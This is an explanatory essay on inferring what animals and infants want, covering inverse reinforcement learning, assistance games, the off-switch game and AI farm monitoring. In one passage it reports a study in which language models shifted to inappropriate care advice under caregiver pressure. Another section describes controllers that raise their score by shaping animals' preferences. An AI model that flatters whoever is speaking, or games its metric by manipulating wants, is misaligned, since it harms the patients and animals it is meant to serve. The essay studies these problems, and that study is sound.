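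Wrong assumptions about how much a being values future rewards are much more dangerous. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank every policy in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. They prove that if a program assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, the reward function it infers can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about that far apart.

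In an example based on theirs, a hen can walk straight to the feeder or go round by a dust bath, and a program assumes that her discount factor is 0.95. Under that assumption, a reward of 95 on reaching the dust bath would cancel a loss of 100 one step later, since 0.95 × 100 = 95. Adding both to the reward function would not change the behaviour the program predicts, so the program can't use her behaviour to determine whether they belong there. But if her discount factor is actually 0.90, together they are worth 95 − 90 = 5 to her, which could make the longer route the better one. Swapping the signs would make them worth −5. With larger rewards and losses, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would make as large a difference.

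Few people would believe that a dust bath is worth 95 to a hen and that leaving it costs her 100. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that a program might escape some of their results by considering only plausible reward functions, provided the true one is among them. Ordinary cases may also be milder than the worst case, as in the mouse dataset where Ke and colleagues' choice of discount factor made little difference. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors about rewards, but more accurate models reduced those errors. The theorems show that a good answer can't be guaranteed, but they don't establish how often a program will fail to give one.

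The same warning applies to a program's assumptions about where each action leads. The choices of the hen in the barn depend on where she thinks the door leads, so a program makes this kind of error if it assumes she knows about the range when she doesn't.

### Modelling ignorance and temptation

One response is to build ignorance and inconsistency into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given what a person did. They tested it on simple maps of a neighbourhood with places to eat.

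In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her on the shorter route, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed. If the program assumes that she thought the noodle shop was open, it infers that she probably likes noodles. If it assumes that she didn't think it was open, her route is equally likely whether she likes noodles or not.

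Similarly, if the hen doesn't know about the range, her staying inside is no evidence of how much she would value it. A standard program would lower its estimate of the range's value to her, but a program that allowed for her possible ignorance would leave that estimate uncertain.

In another test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, because they had taken a detour to avoid the doughnut shop on one trip and might have given in to temptation on the others. Of 50 people asked, 54% chose the cafe. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this result is consistent with an even split and gives the model little support. It does suggest that many people don't assume a person's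 most frequent choice is the one they prefer.

Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because people have long experience of working out what other people want. They have no comparable experience with hens. The program also includes only the biases its designers thought of, and a hen's biases might be quite different.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing biases in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that attributed this to the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

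They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the data contained. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this does not rule out the explanation with every reward reversed. So they also assumed either that the program already knew what the agent wanted in some of the tasks, or that it started by assuming the agent was close to optimal.

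The tests used simulated agents with known biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or underestimating risks. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, so an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better overall. This was partly a limitation of the networks available in 2019. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to help, but the method would still need the extra assumptions.

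Animal researchers could use the version with known rewards, because they can be fairly sure that a hen who has missed a meal wants food. They could study how far ahead she plans for it, how quickly she learns a new route and how she reacts to risk, then use the resulting model of her planning to interpret what she does near the range. This assumes that she plans the same way in both cases, which may not be true. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A hen's skill at getting food may likewise reveal little about how she responds to an open door.

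### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs about wants or rationality *normative assumptions* when nobody can deduce them from behaviour. They reason that people must share many of these assumptions, since people constantly judge what others want and often agree. With animals and infants, researchers can look for support for such assumptions in the being's body, its past, its evolution and its similarity to beings who can describe what they want.

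Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and decides to stay in the game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is even better. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but either one explains her move. Someone who could inspect her thinking could distinguish them by checking whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

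A hen's body offers a partial view of this kind. If her heart beats faster at the door only when the sky is visible, she is more likely to be afraid than indifferent. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that inspecting Alice's thinking would help only if the observer knew what each part of it stood for, and looking at a brain doesn't reveal that. A fast heartbeat, for example, can mean excitement as well as fear.

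**Learning history.** A farmer who knows that a hen grew up in a closed barn has good reason to suspect that she doesn't know about the range. A baby who refuses a bottle may not be hungry, or may have learned that feeding hurts, and a record of earlier feeds could help a doctor tell which. But a record of what happened to a being doesn't show what it learned. A hen who has been outside once may remember the grass, the cold or the dog. Experience can also change what an animal wants as well as what it knows, as the choices of Dawkins's cage-reared hens suggest. An observer could therefore mistake a settled preference for ignorance.

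**Evolutionary function.** Chickens descend from junglefowl, which live in forests and scrub where plants hide them from birds of prey, so fear of open sky is a plausible explanation for the hen in the barn. More generally, behaviour that looks like a mistake might have been a sensible use of limited brainpower in the environment where a species evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this idea for humans but object that it works only if people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

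Natural selection favoured hens that left more offspring, but a broody hen will sit on a china egg, so she apparently wants to sit on something egg-shaped. A system that gave her whatever would increase her number of descendants would be serving a goal she has never had. Farmers have also bred hens for laying, which may have changed what they want in ways that a study of wild birds would miss.

Appealing to evolution doesn't rule out a hen who hates food but still pursues it, either, because selection acts on what an animal does, and she behaves exactly as a hen who wants food would. A better reason to reject that explanation is that wanting something partly means tending to pursue it. But this is only a point about the meaning of "want", and it leaves open whether the hen enjoys the food when she gets it.

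We can also infer what a being wants from its similarity to beings who can tell us. Adults say that needles hurt, and a baby who pulls away from one has similar nerves and makes a similar face, so it would be unreasonable to insist that the baby might be indifferent. This is the best evidence available for infants, although adults don't remember infancy and may have lost some of the wants that babies have. The inference is less reliable for animals more distantly related to us. A dolphin seems to smile because of the shape of its jaw. A person living in a barn with an open door would probably want to go outside, but a hen might not. Even among humans, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so an assumption that seems obvious to one observer may come from that observer's culture.

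These sources are more convincing when they agree, because they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a hen's heart races at the door when the sky is visible, she has been outside before, and she goes out readily once there is cover. Fear is by far the best explanation, although someone could still invent a planner that made other explanations fit.

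## How should an AI system act when its reading may be wrong?

A farmer who concludes that fear of open sky keeps a hen indoors could plant trees across the range. If the farmer is right, the hen gains years of access to grass. If not, the trees may only give cover to foxes. An AI system running the barn would also have to choose whether to act on its best guess, find out more or leave things alone.

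When the person affected is an adult who can talk, researchers describe this choice as an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a person and a machine earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The machine starts with a range of possible reward functions and updates their probabilities as it watches the person. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the machine only watches, the person gains by teaching and the machine gains by asking, because both earn more reward when the machine's estimate of it is more accurate.

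In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers work out when such a machine should let a person stop it. Before taking an action worth *U* to her, the machine can act anyway, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If she stops the plan exactly when *U* is negative, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

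The advantage disappears if the machine has no uncertainty about whether *U* is positive, and it can become a loss if she often decides badly. The researchers' example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Many non-verbal beings would make some decisions as badly as the toddler but make others well. A hen can tell whether the open sky frightens her, but not whether a fox lives behind the new trees.

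### A trial in place of a question

When a being can't answer a question, a system can try a change briefly and watch what happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new lighting schedule has a 60% chance of helping a flock, worth +10, and a 40% chance of harming it, worth −20. Leaving the lights alone is worth 0. Running a week's trial in one pen subtracts 1 from the result.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
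|---|---|---|
| Change the lights at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 |
| Run a trial that always reveals the answer | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5 |
| Run a trial that misreads either outcome a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 − 1 | 2.2 |

The change will probably help, but making it at once is worse than doing nothing because the possible harm is so large. With these numbers, running a trial first is better than either option, as long as the trial misreads the outcome less than about 36% of the time. Running a second trial whenever the first goes well would prevent more harm, but it would lower the expected value slightly, to about 1.96, because the second trial has drawbacks of its own. A system can therefore have good reason to stop testing while it is still unsure.

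The example assumes that the flock is fine as it is. If the present lighting were causing pain, every week of testing would prolong it. The example also assumes a reversible trial, such as a week of brighter light, rather than a permanent change such as trimming a hen's beak. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that a system should start on ambitious plans but pause to gather more information before any single action that would close off its options. The farmer could follow this rule by putting up movable netting before planting trees.

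Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a similar calculation to decide when an assistant should ask a question. The assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately. On household tasks it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In another test, users could correct the assistant after it acted, and it often calculated that asking first would gain nothing. A trial with hens also allows correction after the system acts, but the system has to recognise the correction in the hens' behaviour. The users in these tests were language models that put their corrections into words, so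 the results provide little evidence about that harder step.

A system can also offer a choice and treat refusal as evidence. *Handling and Training of Wild Animals* recommends that zoo trainers signal what is about to happen so the animal can decide how to respond. A feeding robot could likewise hold up the spoon, wait, and stop if the person turned away.

How much a refusal reveals depends on what causes it. A being that accepts 80% of the changes that would help it and 20% of those that would harm it gives the same information as the imperfect trial. A being that accepts half of everything new, good or bad, gives no information, and following its responses would be worth −1 even if the test itself had no downside. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found a related problem in simulations, where help could leave simulated people worse off than no help if it ignored that they were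 still learning what they liked.

A first refusal is a good reason to stop, but not to conclude that the being will never want what was offered. The system can offer it again after the being has had time to explore. If waiting is dangerous, as it may be with a baby who pulls away from an injection, someone with the authority to overrule the refusal should decide whether to go ahead, and should count the baby's distress as a harm.

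### When someone else gives the answers

In an assistance game, the person who answers the system's questions is also the person whose reward counts. But when an owner answers for a dog, or a daughter for her father, a system that learns from those answers may serve the owner or the daughter instead of the dog or the father.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 cases, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. Each case drew on clinical guidance or veterinary reference material and paired the recommended care with a worse alternative. In one, a budgie's owner keeps a dish of grit in the cage to help the bird digest, although budgies don't need grit and can die of a blocked gut if they eat too much.

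A language model played the caregiver under 13 conditions. The caregiver stated no preference, asked for the worse option or asked for the better one. In some conditions the caregiver also spoke in a particular manner, such as pleading fear or stressing practical difficulties. The models under test played the doctor or vet for up to five exchanges, and another model judged their advice. The table shows how often a model gave inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange, counting only cases in which its first answer to a neutral question was appropriate.

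| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver wants the worse option | Caregiver wants the worse option, animals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% | 72.8% |

Most of the failures came after the first answer. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate was 7.1% at the first exchange and 42.0% at the second. The caregiver's manner alone made little difference, but a caregiver who both wanted the worse option and stressed practical difficulties raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 33.9% to 65.2%. A seventh model, Muse Spark 1.3, did much better in the two human groups, with failure rates of 11.1% for older adults and 21.1% for children.

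These figures probably overstate the effect of the caregiver's preference. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 matched pairs of conversations. In the judging model's ratings, a preference for the worse option raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points. In the trainees' ratings, the rise was 20.0 and 16.7 points, mainly because they found more mistakes in the neutral conversations than the model did. With so few pairs, the trainees' results were barely distinguishable from no effect. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing for the same thing, and the study does not show how often real caregivers do.

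The researchers then had the patient make the request in 112 of the cases about older adults. A preference for the worse option raised failures by 35.4 points when the patient expressed it and 33.4 when the caregiver did, a difference well within the margin of error. The models seem to yield to whoever is speaking. This is easier to defend when the patient is speaking, because an adult with capacity may refuse good treatment, but her son has no right to refuse it for her. Yet when caregivers wanted the worse option, the models asked about the patient's own wishes, or advised checking them, in only 12.6% of the answers where they first went wrong and 17.5% of the final answers where their advice stayed sound.

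Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first lowered the failure rate in the children's cases from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A system could also treat a caregiver's wish as evidence about the patient only if the caregiver reports something the patient did or said.

### Monitoring that the farmer pays for

On a farm, the person who gives the AI system feedback is also its buyer. Supporters of these systems make a reasonable case that they improve animal welfare. A North American shed typically holds 20,000 to 40,000 meat chickens, too many for a worker to watch. Sentient Media's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* (2026) reports that cameras and microphones could detect a slight limp or a change in breathing before a person would, so that someone could treat the animal sooner. Sick animals also cost the farmer money, so the farmer's interests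 partly overlap with the animal's.

The farm's interests and the animals' interests coincide less when ignoring an illness costs the farm little. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, point out that a company can set its detectors to catch bird flu at the first sign while missing most broken keel bones in hens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a hen costs the farm 1 and an untreated fracture costs it 2. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a fracture is above 50%. If the farm also had to count the hen's pain as a loss of 18, checking would be worthwhile above 5%. The same detector could be set to either threshold, and a customer told only that the farm used AI to look for fractures would not know which.

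Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch's larger worry is that automatic monitoring could lead more farms to use cages. Inspecting birds in cages stacked four high is slow and sometimes dangerous for workers, so monitoring saves the most labour in one of the worst kinds of housing. With more birds in cages, the average bird might live worse even if each caged bird lived a little better. The ethicist Leonie Bossert and her colleagues, quoted by Sentient Media, add that people already know what causes much of the pain on farms, including poor housing and painful routine procedures, and could spend the money on preventing it instead.

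The shift to cages is still a prediction. Pain detection for livestock remains largely experimental, and Asterisk's *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* describes a 2024 industry meeting where as many people talked about obstacles to farm technology as about its promise. But the incentive is clear enough to justify rules before the systems spread. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch would forbid companies to use AI as a reason to pack animals more tightly or to make a detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms. They would also require companies to publish what their systems find and what they do about it, and to leave farmers the decisions they now make.

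### Giving the animal the controls

An AI system has less to guess about if the animal can work the equipment itself. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes a similar approach for people, in which a machine tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next instead of estimating what they want.

*Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal-Computer Interaction* (Browning and Veit, 2024) reviews devices that give animals such influence. Cows work as hard for an automated brush as for fresh food. Pet parrots have chosen a partner and placed video calls. Saki monkeys could turn on sounds by entering a tube, and often picked ones the experimenters had not expected them to like, such as traffic. *Promoting Good Nonhuman Primate Welfare outside Regular Working Hours* describes marmosets that could control extra light and heat. These devices also work at night, when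 keepers have gone home.

Having control may matter in itself. *The Influence of Predictability and Controllability on Stress Responses* tested sheep with a virtual fence, which plays a warning sound before giving an electric shock. Sheep that had learned to avoid the shock by responding to the sound behaved much like sheep with no fence, while sheep that heard the sound but could not avoid the shock reacted more strongly. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes an older experiment in which dogs repeatedly given inescapable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have escaped. An AI system that ignores every refusal might similarly teach a being to stop refusing, and the lack of refusals would then look like consent.

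A record of button presses still needs interpreting. Browning and Veit report that primates and rodents given a light switch press it whether the light is on or off, so the number of presses may show only that they like having an effect. The time they spend in each level of light is better evidence of which level they prefer. An animal's choice may also have effects it can't foresee. In *Lengthened circadian rhythms in mice with self-controlled ambient light intensity*, mice switched their lighting between four levels by poking their noses into holes, and their daily rhythms grew longer.

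Other limits are practical. Orangutans have fought over a touchscreen, and zoo staff name cost as the main barrier. Hens that share a barn can't each set its temperature, though a designer could heat one end and let them move. A farm could use a screen as a cheap substitute for company, or make animals operate it to get food they need. *The use of technology as environmental enrichment in zoos* (Hryhorenko, McWhorter and Whittaker, 2025) found mostly positive or neutral effects in 25 studies and some negative ones, so keepers should watch how each device affects the animals that use it.

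### When the system changes what the being wants

Suppose a barn controller scores a point whenever a hen has what she would choose. It can raise its score by opening the range, or by rearing chicks indoors so that they may later choose to stay there, as Dawkins's cage-reared hens at first tended to choose the cage. Rearing them indoors is cheaper, and the score does not distinguish between the two methods.

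*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes the same problem in people. A recommendation feed, for example, can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan within a weekend. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should judge a system by how it changes people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection. Animals and infants can't give that kind of endorsement.

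Some induced preferences are no cause for concern. A dog that learns to enjoy visits to the vet is better off, and a hen that gets used to the range can still go back inside. A reasonable test is to let the animal get to know both options, then choose again. A controller should get no credit for a preference it created by withholding the alternative. The test would reveal such a preference in the indoor chicks. It is less clear for mink that have never swum, because introducing them to a pool may create the want the test is supposed to measure.

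Breeding is harder to judge because no individual changes her mind. Hens bred to enjoy cages never wanted anything else, and the hens that would have wanted grass do not exist. The enjoyment may not be real, because a company that selects birds for calm behaviour and few distress calls might get birds that suffer without showing it. All the measures it had bred for would improve while the birds' lives stayed the same or got worse. An inspector should therefore check the result with measures the breeders did not use.

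### Checking the system without an answer

Other checks also need evidence that the system did not learn from. In the lighting example, a favourable result from the imperfect trial raises the probability that the change helps from 60% to about 86%. A second favourable result, from an equally reliable measure with independent errors, would raise it to 96%. If the second measure only repeats the first, the probability stays at 86%. Heart rate and restlessness may both rise with excitement, so their agreement adds little. How often hens return to the lit pen and how often they injure each other are more nearly independent. Agreement with the labels used to train the system adds nothing, because those labels already contain somebody's guess.

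A system can also predict choices the animal has not yet faced. Before anyone puts netting over the range, the system should record a forecast of how many hens will go out. That forecast should beat a simple one, such as "the same number as last week". If it does, the result would support the system's account of what the hens want, given some outside assumptions about how they act on their wants. The system should also forecast injuries and illness. *The Specification Trap* (2025) warns that an inferred reward function may stop applying once a system changes the environment, which is a reason to repeat these tests after every large change.

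Somebody with no stake in the result should do the checking. A farm that examines only the hens its system flags will find false alarms but never missed cases. An auditor could examine a random sample of the hens the system passed as healthy. If 300 sampled hens had no fractures, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the hens passed had one. If 30 of the 300 had fractures, the system would be missing many cases. As in the masked tests of facilitated communication, the auditor should not know what the system reported about each bird. A care home could use the same method by having an outside nurse assess residents whom the software scored as free of pain.

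### Preferences, welfare and other animals

Suppose a cat wants to go out and her house is next to a busy road. A system that served her preferences would open the door, while one that served her welfare would first estimate how much she enjoys being outside and how likely a car is to hit her.

Browning and Veit take the second view. They define welfare as the balance of an animal's pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and value choice because animals enjoy choosing or use it to get things they enjoy. Wemelsfelder (2025), in *Animal agency*, a briefing for Scottish policy on farm animals, gives choice more importance and describes animals as motivated to make decisions that shape their daily lives. Someone who valued making such decisions for its own sake might accept a shorter but freer life for the cat.

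Serving only an animal's preferences fails when it can't detect a danger or when someone has shaped its wants, while serving only its welfare lets a system overrule it based on measurements that are often poor. A mix seems better, in which the animal decides unless there is specific evidence of serious harm, similar to the harm threshold for overriding parents' decisions. For example, the cat's owner could fence the garden and then leave the door open. Someone must still decide how much risk counts as serious. *The Specification Trap* argues that if values such as freedom and safety have no common scale, there is no single true reward function for an AI system to learn in an assistance game.

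The fenced garden may suit the cat but not the birds in it. To weigh one species against another, a system needs some estimate of how much each can feel. Anima International, an animal advocacy group, cites estimates of animals' capacity for pleasure and suffering relative to a human's, made by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The median is 0.515 for a pig and 0.031 for a shrimp, so about 17 shrimp would count for as much as one pig. But the 90% ranges run from 0.005 to 1.031 for pigs and from 0 to 1.149 for shrimp, so a shrimp could count for nothing or for more than a pig. A system that used only the medians would hide nearly all of this uncertainty.

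Keepers rarely do such sums. A farmer shuts the hens in at night although the fox is hungry, and most people would say that the farmer is responsible for the hens and not for the fox. That reason comes from the farmer's role, not from either animal's preferences or welfare. A system that managed a whole forest would have no such role, and would have to treat the fox's hunger and the rabbit's death as equally its responsibility. Anima International raises the possibility that future AI could end predation with *gene drives*, which spread altered genes through a wild population. Nobody could try that for a week in one pen, because the altered genes might keep spreading after the trial was supposed to end.
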